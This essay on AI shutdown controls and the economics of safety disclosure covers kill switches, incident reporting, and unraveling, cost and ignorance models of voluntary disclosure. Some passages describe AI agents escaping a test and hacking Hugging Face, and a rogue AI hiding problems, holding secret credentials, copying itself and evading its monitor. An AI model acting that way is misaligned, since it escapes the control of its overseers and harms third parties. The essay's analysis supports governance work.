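# Why AI developers may underprovide visible shutdown controls and safety disclosures

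## What developers can show or withhold about stopping an AI system

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of them keep their best models on servers and sell access over the internet, so they can also withdraw it. A shutdown control is any means of stopping, suspending or slowing a model, from cutting off one account to halting the model everywhere. Outsiders rarely see these controls and know about them mostly from what developers choose to publish and what comes out when something goes wrong.

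Economists have long studied when sellers voluntarily disclose what they know about their products. Their models may apply to AI because a developer can lose by disclosing information. Buyers who hear about an elaborate shutdown control may wonder why the product needs one, and competitors and plaintiffs can use a candid account of a failed test. Such losses may lead developers to build too few shutdown controls, disclose too little, or both. Determining whether they do requires knowing what developers could disclose and to whom.

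### The kinds of shutdown control

When a user sends a request, the developer's servers run the model to compute a reply. Engineers call this running of the model inference. Stopping it stops everything, which is usually far more than an incident calls for, so developers need milder options too. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted these options into a scheme for companies that control access to their models. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced that July, uses the same term and much the same list. Between them they cover these measures:

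- Stopping inference, so that the model produces nothing for anyone. A developer can go further and cut the power to the servers, or delete the model.
- Ending user access while the model itself keeps running. The developer can leave it open to an approved list, such as emergency services or outside auditors.
- Suspending accounts, which may mean one person, a group, or everyone whose use fits a suspicious pattern.
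- Throttling, which means capping requests per hour, the number of users or the computing power the model gets. Misuse continues, but more slowly.
- Restricting what the model can do, for instance by filtering its outputs or blocking it from browsing the web.
- Reverting to an older model, so that customers keep a weaker service instead of none.

Anthropic had to use some of these controls on 12 June 2026, when a US government order barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it disabled both models for every customer and left its others running. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that customers could still use the older Claude Opus 4.8. Americans lost access to the two newest models as well because Anthropic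 could not check nationality at scale and so could not limit the shutdown to foreign nationals, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

Some shutdown controls are much more precise. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, makes a product for businesses that run AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

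### Why there is no single switch

A company can easily stop an AI system if it knows where the system is running and owns the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Vermeer thought doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

Stopping an AI system is complicated partly because different people own different parts of the machinery. Controls can sit in the chips, the data centre, the network or the software, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that whoever can act at a given level may not be the developer. Controls at each level can also be narrow or broad; an operator might disconnect one chip or the entire building.

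*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating steps for stopping an AI system and how each could fail. First, the developer or its customer has to notice the problem, which the system may be hiding. They can then revoke the system's passwords and network access, unless it has acquired credentials that no human knows about. The developer can shut the model down, but copies may be running on other people's hardware. After that, the decision passes to data centre operators, then to network companies, and finally to electricity grid operators, though backup generators may keep the servers running. The paper gives the example of a firm that licenses a model for private use and adapts it for its own business. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch off the adapted system.

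Developers have the least control over models whose weights, the numbers that training produces, they have published. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer can take down its own service and ask websites to remove the file, but it cannot reach the copies already on other people's disks. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their scheme because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A leak has the same effect as a release, and it can also weaken other companies' controls. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, users of a leaked model work out how to defeat the filters on a rival's closed model, and the rival has to withdraw its product.

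A working shutdown control is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and urged developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. A developer's incident capacity consists of the staff, monitoring, drills and procedures it needs to decide when to use the control.

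### What developers share, report and write down

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, separates three activities that are often treated as one. Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions, ideally before anything has gone wrong. Six member companies agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets some definition. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, which falls mostly to the developer's own staff, under time pressure.

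A company might file every report on time and still be unable to stop its model. The Frontier Model Forum warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. It also expects companies to share less with their peers if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

The public learns most of what it knows about how developers would stop an AI system from four kinds of document. One is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. These conditions mostly concern models that prove too capable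 for the available safeguards, and they do not explain how to stop a live system that has started to misbehave.

Developers release a system card with a new model to describe the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards. An incident report explains a failure after it happens. For example, OpenAI published a 37-page technical account after its agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

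The containment plan is the document that bears most directly on shutdown. It sets out what the developer does when its own model acts against instructions, including who decides to shut it down. Such plans are hard to find in public. The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, found no published control plans for several companies.

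### Having a control, saying so, and proving that it works

One company in that assessment told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had several mechanisms for containing safety incidents quickly, but it had published no formal plan. If the answer was accurate, the company had controls that its customers could not have known about.

OpenAI has disclosed more. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Readers now know the rule, but they have to trust that engineers follow it, even when tired.

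To prove that its controls work, a developer has to test them, preferably with a test that it could fail. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring, ten times each. Axios reported that the monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time, so it caught the other twelve on only some runs. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Outsiders can learn much more from these unflattering results than from a statement that monitoring exists.

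Evidence that a developer can stop an AI system in one situation may not show that it can do so in another. Anthropic's June shutdown is good evidence that the company can withdraw a product from all its customers, but hardly any evidence that it would notice an agent misbehaving inside its own network and halt it in time. A developer may also have a control but not use it everywhere. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not turned them on for the evaluations in which the July breach began.

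### Who is listening

Customers want to know whether an AI service will stay available. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown of the AI they rely on. A customer who knows how a shutdown would unfold can arrange a backup, but might also choose another provider. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to break some customers' applications and send those customers to competitors.

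For investors, a shutdown control reduces the risk of a ruinous accident but increases the risk of interrupted revenue. Which risk matters more to them probably depends on how many businesses rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but almost nothing depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that many others depend on, and that shareholders will be among those who object.

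Rivals can copy a good safety method without paying for it, or advertise that their own service never stops. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement partly addresses this by letting members use what they learn only for safety and security.

Regulators and lawmakers use disclosures to decide what to ask next and what to require, and lawmakers can hold a company to what it has put in writing. In August 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui were among those who wrote to OpenAI asking about its safeguards. OpenAI's reply described work on automated shutdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

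A record of dangers the company knew about, or of a control it had and did not use, can help a plaintiff show that the company should have acted. Judges may also have to order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms will not act, the realistic route in the United States is through the courts.

Attackers can also use safety documents to plan their attacks. A shutdown control is itself a target, because whoever captures it can turn off other people's systems. A 2024 proposal for remotely licensed AI chips, summarised on Slashdot, raised this danger about its own idea. The AI system may also act as an attacker, if it is capable enough to use a public description of its monitor to evade monitoring.

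### What "underprovide" means

A developer underprovides a shutdown control when it supplies less than it would if it also counted the harm to third parties. Let $x$ be the amount of control, $C(x)$ its cost, $B(x)$ what it saves the developer and $E(x)$ the harm it spares third parties. The developer chooses $x$ to maximise $B(x) - C(x)$. If it counted third parties, it would maximise $B(x) + E(x) - C(x)$. If further control keeps reducing harm to third parties, the second objective normally gives a higher $x$, and the difference between the two values is the underprovision.

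Suppose a yearly shutdown drill costs \$2 million and reduces expected losses by \$1 million for the developer and \$5 million for outsiders. The drill has a net benefit of \$4 million, but the developer loses \$1 million by holding it and so has a reason not to.

But $E(x)$ can shrink or turn negative. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in some industries an abrupt shutdown could itself kill people, so a missing control is not necessarily underprovided. They still think that the costs to the developer and the fear of falling behind less careful competitors may call for regulation, industry standards or financial incentives. Vermeer told Hall more bluntly that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. Both are expert judgements that don't include an estimate of how large the gap is.

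Disclosing too little about shutdown controls is a separate failing from having inadequate ones. The company that described its containment mechanisms only in a survey may have had good ones, in which case outsiders lacked information rather than protection. Conversely, a developer could have an impressive safety framework on paper but nobody on call at night. The remedies also differ. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain controls and report incidents to the government, but it would exempt the nonpublic information they submit from freedom-of-information requests.

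Developers also should not disclose everything. A developer that published its alert thresholds and its monitor's blind spots would help attackers. Published test questions lose their value once developers can train their models on them. Reports written in the first days after an incident may be wrong, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions against deadlines that assume the investigation is finished. Companies also have ordinary reasons to protect customer data and trade secrets.

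A company with weak controls can give all the same reasons for its silence as a company with strong ones. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the company has let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three people to work inside OpenAI for a total of six days after the July breach. OpenAI could redact what they wrote, but beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) carries METR's statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Fortune reported, however, that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July.

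MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement that Google tried that August with AVERI, an auditing organisation. AVERI tested the Gemini model without seeing its weights, using questions that Google never saw. Google received a confidential report on the results, while the public got a description of the method but no safety score.

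## The theory that silence gives firms away, and when it fails

After AVERI tested Gemini, Google had the results but the public did not, so anyone deciding whether to rely on the model had to guess them. Economists have an argument, called unraveling, for assuming that undisclosed results are bad. If buyers assume the worst of every silent firm, any firm with better results will disclose them, and only the worst firms will stay silent.

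Two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, made the argument that a firm's silence reveals poor quality. If it held for AI, developers could not hide weak shutdown controls for long, and disclosure laws would be unnecessary. In practice, many sellers stay silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a 2010 research review by Dranove and Jin, puts the reasons for this silence first among its theoretical questions.

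### How unraveling works

Suppose that every developer has a shutdown readiness score from 0 (it could not stop its systems at all) to 100 (it could stop them quickly in any emergency). Scores are spread evenly across this range. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it or say nothing. Buyers pay whatever they expect the score to be, so a developer they expect to score 70 can charge 70.

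If every developer stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 50. A developer at 80 can raise its price by 30 by proving its score, and everyone else above 50 also gains by disclosing. Only developers between 0 and 50 then stay silent. Their average is 25, so buyers now pay silent developers 25, and those between 25 and 50 start to disclose. The price paid to silent developers falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and keeps falling until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

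Buyers and developers can work out the result without going through these rounds, because no cutoff above 0 is stable. Wherever the cutoff is, the silent group's average lies halfway between 0 and its best member, so that member always does better by disclosing.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) applies the same logic to company reporting, but cautions that its assumptions might not always hold. In the example they are these:

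- Buyers can verify what a developer discloses.
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- Buyers know that the developer knows its own score.
- Buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.
- There is one audience, it has no other information, and everyone knows that it prefers a higher score.

### Claims that nobody can check

If developers could lie and get away with it, all of them would claim 100. Buyers would ignore the claims and pay every developer 50, and a developer that really was at 100 could do nothing to get more.

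Customers can verify some parts of shutdown readiness themselves, as they did when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. An outsider who wanted to verify how well a company could contain an agent inside its own network would have to run a drill with the company's cooperation and publish the result without the company editing it. So unraveling is more plausible for controls over customers' access than for containment inside the company.

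Developers can also prove claims that tell buyers little. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, point out that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to classify the ways a firm can manage evidence of risk. It can influence which research gets done, limit who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. Only limiting who sees the results counts as silence in the unraveling argument, so the argument barely applies to the other three.

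### When proof costs money

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure to the theory. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), economists usually interpret this cost as the expense of making a claim credible, or as the harm that follows when regulators, consumers or competitors learn what a firm disclosed.

Let the cost be $c$ and let $\tau$ be the cutoff above which developers disclose. A developer exactly at the cutoff nets $\tau - c$ by disclosing. By staying silent it gets the average of the silent group, which is $\tau/2$. The two must be equal, so

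$$\tau - c = \frac{\tau}{2}, \qquad \tau = 2c.$$

If proving a score costs 15, the cutoff is 30 and the weakest 30% of developers stay silent. Buyers pay a silent developer 15, and a developer scoring 30 would also be left with 15 after paying to prove its score. Once the cost reaches 50, no developer discloses.

Disclosure lowers developers' earnings as a group. Without it, they would earn 50 on average. When disclosure costs 15, seven in ten developers pay for it and the average falls to 39.5, because buyers' total willingness to pay does not rise to cover the cost. Each strong developer discloses so that buyers won't group it with weaker ones, but developers would earn more on average if they could all agree not to disclose.

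Running a drill or hiring an outside evaluator to prove readiness to shut down an AI system is probably cheap for a frontier developer. The developer is likely to lose more from what attackers and plaintiffs could do with the results.

The example also assumes that buyers pay the full value of each point of readiness. Many of the people an uncontrolled AI system could hurt are not customers of its developer, and customers may not pay much to protect strangers. If buyers pay only a fraction $w$ of a point's value, the cutoff becomes $2c/w$. At $w = 0.3$, the same cost of 15 raises the cutoff from 30 to 100, and every developer stays silent. A cost that looks small next to the social value of the information can therefore stop all disclosure if buyers pay for only a small part of that value.

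When more parties hold the information, such as evaluators or other developers, each one may become less likely to disclose it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) found that, under its assumptions, this happens when disclosure is costly, while the opposite happens when concealment is costly.

### When the developer may not know

Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, kept the assumption that disclosure is free but assumed that some firms do not know their own quality. Those firms cannot prove their ignorance, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent firm lacks information or is hiding it.

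Suppose that only half of developers know their readiness. The ignorant half must stay silent and averages 50. Informed developers below some cutoff $\tau$ hide among them. The price of silence is the average over both groups, and a developer at the cutoff must be indifferent between that price and its own score, which gives

$$50 - \tau = \frac{\tau^2}{200}, \qquad \tau \approx 41.4.$$

About 71% of developers then stay silent, including the 50% that don't know their score and another 21% that know theirs is below 41. Buyers pay each silent developer 41, which is more than any developer hiding a bad score should get but less than the average score of 50 among developers that don't know theirs.

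Even if only a few developers really do not know their readiness, many others can stay silent by passing for one of them. If $u$ is the share that do not know, the cutoff in this example is $100\sqrt{u}/(1+\sqrt{u})$. The cutoff is still 24 when that share is 10%, and it is 9 when the share is 1%.

This assumption of full knowledge seems especially weak for shutdown controls. Anthropic, for instance, learned of some flaws in its monitoring only from METR. A developer may know that it can cut off every customer but have little idea how its staff would handle an agent that misbehaves overnight. Outsiders know even less about which drills a company has held. The model then predicts that much of the silence will last, and that buyers will be wrong to treat all of it as a sign that firms are hiding bad news.

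### Choosing not to know

A developer may be ignorant by choice, not only by bad luck, because it decides whether to test and may prefer not to know what a test would show. Economists call this strategic ignorance, and a law that forces firms to disclose can make it worse.

Suppose no developer knows its score, but a test would reveal it. Under a duty to disclose test results, an untested developer gets 50. A tested developer gets its true score, which also averages 50, minus the cost of the test, so no developer has a reason to pay for testing.

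Without the duty, a developer that tests has a 50% chance of scoring below 50, in which case it says nothing and still gets a price of 50. Otherwise it proves its score and gets 75 on average. Its expected price is 62.5, so it will test as long as the test costs less than 12.5. When other developers start testing, buyers become more suspicious of silence and the gain from testing rises, reaching about 17 once half of developers know their scores.

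In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied tests that cost nothing. A developer that may hide the result can only gain from a free test, so buyers assume that every developer has taken it. A silent developer then can't credibly claim that it hasn't tested, and unraveling occurs. If disclosure is mandatory, taking the test becomes a gamble between a high price and a low one, which a risk-averse developer will decline.

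Joseph Farrell (1986) and Steven Shavell (1994) observed that firms have more reason to gather information when they may keep it to themselves. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) asked whether society is better off when disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. In their model, the cost of finding out how much harm a product does varies by firm. Consumers differ in how much they want the product, and some should stop buying it if the harm is high.

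In that model, a duty to disclose ensures that consumers hear all the bad news firms have and do not unfairly suspect firms that have none. Under voluntary disclosure, however, firms test more, so more of them discover that their product is safer than average and can tell consumers who would otherwise not have bought it. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better, but they found no simple condition that determines which one is.

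Firms in the model have some reason to test even under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its risk can choose a better price, but this incentive is usually too weak. When demand is linear, information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

A duty to disclose can reduce testing, but it doesn't always do so. Sengupta (2017), in *Information Acquisition and Disclosure of Environmental Risk*, modelled two competing firms that can study the hazards of their own production, and found that a duty to publish strengthens their strategic incentive to investigate. Schweizer (2015) found that a party that can gather information before negotiating a contract may gather too little even when disclosure is voluntary, unless it has nearly all the bargaining power, in which case it generally gathers too much.

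The running example leaves out another reason for frontier developers to test. They can learn from a failed drill what to fix, and fixing their monitoring may prevent a ruinous accident. Total ignorance is therefore probably rare. Developers are more likely to skip a test that would mainly produce an embarrassing document, such as a rehearsal of how the company would contain its own model, written up by outsiders.

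A developer can also choose a test that reveals little. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) considers someone who designs a test, may or may not get evidence from it, and can pretend to have got none. If the test often yields no evidence, the designer does best with a pass-or-fail test. For shutdown readiness, that might mean publishing that a drill met its target without saying how long the shutdown took. A developer that missed the target would say nothing, and buyers could not be sure it had held a drill.

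Regulators could avoid these problems by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and require mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. AI regulators would have to write such rules for systems that change every few months.

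### How liability changes the decision to test

Polinsky and Shavell's results depend on who pays when a product hurts someone. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In their model, firms take exactly the required care, so they never pay, and testing and disclosure work just as they would without liability.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers know the firm will compensate them in full, so they ignore risk when they shop. A duty to disclose therefore doesn't change what firms earn or how much they test. Firms still want to know the risk because they bear the cost. They may even volunteer bad news if customers can prevent accidents by using the product differently, since fewer accidents mean less compensation to pay.

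That seems promising for AI, but full compensation seems unlikely for the accidents people worry about most. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, assumed that a firm's losses are capped, so it never pays for all the damage it may cause. In their model, firms that suspect their product is riskier investigate more before launch, but still less than they should.

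Liability can also distort testing. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* (2026), considered harm that nobody could have known about until the product had already hurt some consumers. A strictly liable seller has reason to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public notices, but also to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result. AI developers' staff talk to one another and to journalists, so fear of leaks could discourage a written containment exercise even when no law would require the company to publish it.

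Higher damages for hiding information can also reduce disclosure, a paradox that *Damages and Materiality* (2024) attributes to Dye. Investors who expect compensation for hidden bad news pay more for the shares of silent firms, which makes silence more attractive. But Schantl and Wagenhofer found in 2024 that higher damages do not reduce disclosure when firms care enough about the harm concealment does to their reputation.

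Fines raise a similar difficulty because they can discourage firms from investigating harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can spend resources either on making its product work or on investigating whether it causes harm. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale, and can fine the firm only with proof of harm. When expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows the product unless someone proves harm, so the firm can gain nothing by investigating and risks a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. The firm could escape the ban by investigating, but the efficient fine would then take all of its profit. In both cases, the rules that lead to the regulator's best decisions give the firm no reason to investigate.

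Figueroa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never provided them, and later disbanded the team. Their model fits this kind of choice between safety research and product development better than it fits shutdown, because it mainly concerns products that a firm cannot easily modify after discovering harm. An AI developer can improve its monitoring or withdraw a system within hours, so it has more to gain from looking for problems than the firm in their model.

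### When buyers do not notice

Unraveling needs buyers who notice that a developer has said nothing and ask why. Suppose that a share $f$ of buyers read silence as average and keep paying 50, while the rest reason correctly. A silent developer then earns a weighted average of 50 and $\tau/2$. Setting that equal to the score at the cutoff gives

$$\tau = 50f + (1-f)\frac{\tau}{2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{100f}{1+f}.$$

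The cutoff is about 17 if a fifth of buyers are inattentive and 33 if half are. Even if all buyers are inattentive, the cutoff is only 50, because a developer with an above-average score can still profit from proving it. Inattention therefore lets weak developers benefit from staying silent, but it does not explain why strong ones would do so.

Some buyers may not know there is anything to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, studied a monopolist some of whose customers have never thought about a product's possible harm. The more such customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, since a disclosure would alert them. If the firm can target its message to people who already know about the issue, it discloses more. A developer might similarly brief a bank's security team on its shutdown procedures but leave them off its public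 website.

Attention to shutdown readiness must vary a great deal among users. A hospital or bank that runs its business on a model has the staff to ask for a containment plan and notice when none arrives. Few people using a free chatbot will wonder whether one exists. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute partly make up for this by publishing comparisons that list what each company has left out. But a comparison puts pressure on a developer only if it affects what customers buy or what regulators do. Experiments, covered later, give a better idea of how many people draw the right inference from a developer's silence.

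### When the audience is divided or already informed

Everyone in the running example wants more readiness, and developers know this. But an actual customer might worry that a developer with a powerful shutdown control will use it and interrupt the service. A developer that does not know which kind of customer it faces can find it safer to stay silent.

Suppose half of customers pay a developer's score $x$ and the other half, who dread interruptions, pay $100 - x$. A developer that proves a score of 90 gets either 90 or 10, depending on the customer. If strong and weak developers stay silent in equal numbers, both kinds of customer expect a score of 50 and pay 50. Disclosure and silence have the same average payoff, but silence carries no risk, so a cautious developer says nothing. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a more general version where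 firms with extreme information stay silent and those in the middle disclose. The result requires both aversion to risk and uncertainty about what customers want. If the developer did not mind risk, it would compare average payoffs and the unraveling argument would apply again.

Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, reached a related result without uncertainty about the audience. When a product has several qualities and consumers weigh them differently, a firm may stay silent whether its product is good or bad, even if disclosure is free. AI services also have several qualities, and customers who want uninterrupted service may value a shutdown control differently from those who fear accidents. *Disclosure depends on who listens* (2025) considers an audience that can also include competitors. The next section covers what competitors learn from a disclosure and whether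 a visible control makes a product look dangerous.

Strong firms may also keep quiet because people already think well of them, which economists call countersignaling. Suppose three developers have readiness of 20, 60 and 100, and a certificate that costs 5 proves only that its holder is above 40. Buyers have also heard rumours, so the strong developer always has a good reputation, the weak one always has a bad one, and the middling one has a good one a quarter of the time.

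In one stable outcome, only the middling developer gets the certificate. Buyers know this and pay it 60, so it nets 55 after paying for the certificate. Without the certificate, it would sometimes be mistaken for the strong developer and get 100, but more often it would be mistaken for the weak one and get 20, for an average of 40. The strong developer goes without the certificate because buyers who see a good reputation and no certificate pay 100, whereas with a certificate they would take it for the middling developer and pay 60.

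Bond and Zeng cite two cases that fit either explanation. Luca and Smith found in 2015 that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools were the most likely. Bederson and colleagues found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

Countersignaling is probably a minor reason for silence about shutdown controls. It works only if buyers have another fairly reliable way to tell strong firms from weak ones, and there is no long public record of AI containment. A developer that has never had a serious incident may have excellent controls or may have been lucky. A famous company might still stay silent because it expects customers to trust its reputation, but customers couldn't infer from its silence whether it deserves that trust.

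### When only the developer knows the cost

Bertomeu and colleagues unified most of these models by giving each firm its own disclosure cost, which outsiders cannot see. If every firm's cost is zero, the model produces the original unraveling. If every firm has the same positive cost, it becomes Jovanovic and Verrecchia's model. It becomes Dye's model if the cost is zero for informed firms and infinite for uninformed ones, since a firm cannot prove a score it does not know.

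Silence is harder to interpret when buyers can't see what disclosure would cost each developer. In the running example, if half of developers could disclose for nothing and the other half would lose 30, the average cost would still be 15. Buyers would then pay about 21 for a silent developer's product. Developers with no cost would disclose if they scored above 21, and those with a high cost only if they scored above 51. The silent share would rise from 30% to 36%. A developer at 45 with sensitive security arrangements would now stay silent while one at 25 with nothing to protect would disclose, so buyers who preferred the one that disclosed would choose the worse developer.

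Bertomeu and colleagues also corrected a common belief that any cost of disclosure must keep some firms silent. Everyone can disclose in equilibrium as long as no firm's cost exceeds the value of what it has to reveal. A flat cost of 15 violates this condition because a developer with a readiness score of 10 would lose money by disclosing, but a cost proportional to readiness satisfies it. If disclosure costs each developer a fifth of its score, the best silent developer keeps 80% of its score by disclosing and only 50% by staying silent, so it discloses. The next-best developer then does the same, and so on down to 0.

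In this example, every developer discloses if the cost is less than half of its score, and none does if the cost is higher. At 60%, the strongest developer would net only 40 by disclosing, less than the 50 it gets if everyone is silent. Bertomeu and colleagues observe that the mathematics is the same as in George Akerlof's market for lemons, which explains why owners of good used cars may not sell them when buyers cannot judge quality.

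With a cost of 60%, full disclosure is still an equilibrium as long as buyers would pay a silent developer nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that it would not last. Silent developers could suggest that buyers treat them as average, and the suggestion would be accurate because all developers would prefer silence on those terms. The paper also shows more generally that full disclosure is vulnerable to this kind of suggestion whenever an equilibrium with some silence also exists.

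Very bad outcomes can restore unraveling. Bertomeu and colleagues consider a distribution with heavy tails, in which extreme values are fairly common. The average silent firm is then worse than the best silent firm by a fixed amount, however far the cutoff falls into the lower tail. If disclosure costs less than that amount, firms will pay to disclose, so silence cannot last. In the evenly spread example, the gap shrinks as the cutoff falls, until disclosure is no longer worth the cost.

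How the theory applies to AI depends on how much harm buyers think a silent developer's system could do. If they expect a few hours of confusion at worst, moderate disclosure costs will keep many developers quiet. If they think it might cause a catastrophe that would hurt them too, they could offer a silent developer so little that disclosure would be worth almost any cost. A serious accident at one company might persuade buyers that the risk is this severe, and so lead to more disclosure than years of requests would.

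Bertomeu and colleagues also found that full revelation is possible if firms can publicly spend money on something that proves nothing. A developer with a score of 10 that cannot afford a real audit could visibly spend 10, and buyers would infer its score from the amount. The developer would be left with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that firms would naturally settle on this arrangement.

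Random disclosure costs help explain why firms sometimes volunteer bad news, which the simpler models rule out. In 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could forecast their own earnings, Bertomeu and colleagues found that companies disclosed good news more often but also published many forecasts below what analysts expected. The estimated disclosure costs varied so widely that, under the model's assumptions, about a third of companies would have gained something from disclosing regardless of the news. The estimate assumes that a company's disclosure costs are unrelated to its prospects, and the data cannot show whether that is true.

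Some AI developers may likewise benefit from admitting a failure. If the facts of its July breach were going to come out anyway, OpenAI would have lost little, or even gained, by publishing its account. The account is therefore not strong evidence that OpenAI would reveal a weakness that nobody else had seen.

### What this predicts for shutdown readiness

A developer is likely to face several of these obstacles at once. The table shows the running example when disclosure costs 15, half of developers don't know their own readiness, and a fifth of buyers are inattentive. These three numbers are invented, since nobody has measured any of them for AI.

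| Obstacles | Informed developers disclose above | Share of all developers silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| A fifth of buyers inattentive | 17 | 17% |
| Cost of 15 | 30 | 30% |
| Half of developers ignorant | 41 | 71% |
| Cost of 15 and half ignorant | 57 | 79% |
| All three | 59 | 79% |

Buyers' inattention matters much less once the other obstacles are present. When a developer might be silent because it hasn't tested its controls, attentive buyers pay almost as much for its product as inattentive ones do. Teaching buyers to be more suspicious would then have little effect, and making it easy for outsiders to find out whether a developer has tested its controls would have more.

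These models predict that the developers that disclose most will usually be better prepared, and that they will discuss controls they can easily demonstrate without helping attackers. They also predict that many developers will stay silent and that buyers won't be able to tell which of them are hiding something. Developers should conceal a known, severe weakness less often than they fail to look for one, but under these models a developer that finds one has a strong incentive to say nothing.

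Silence also weakens the incentive to build better controls. Under full unraveling, each extra point of readiness adds a point to a developer's price. With all three obstacles, a silent developer earns about 44 whatever its score. A developer that raised its readiness from 5 to 55 would still be below the cutoff and would earn nothing more from its customers. Raising it from 5 to 90, an 85-point improvement, would increase its earnings by about 31 after the cost of disclosure. The developer would still benefit from having fewer accidents, but higher earnings would do little to fund the controls that prevent them.

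## What a warning or a shutdown control reveals to rivals and buyers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and set up a programme, Project Glasswing, to help defenders fix the affected systems. The warning also showed competitors that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, starts from this episode and asks why a developer would publish a warning that might speed up a rival.

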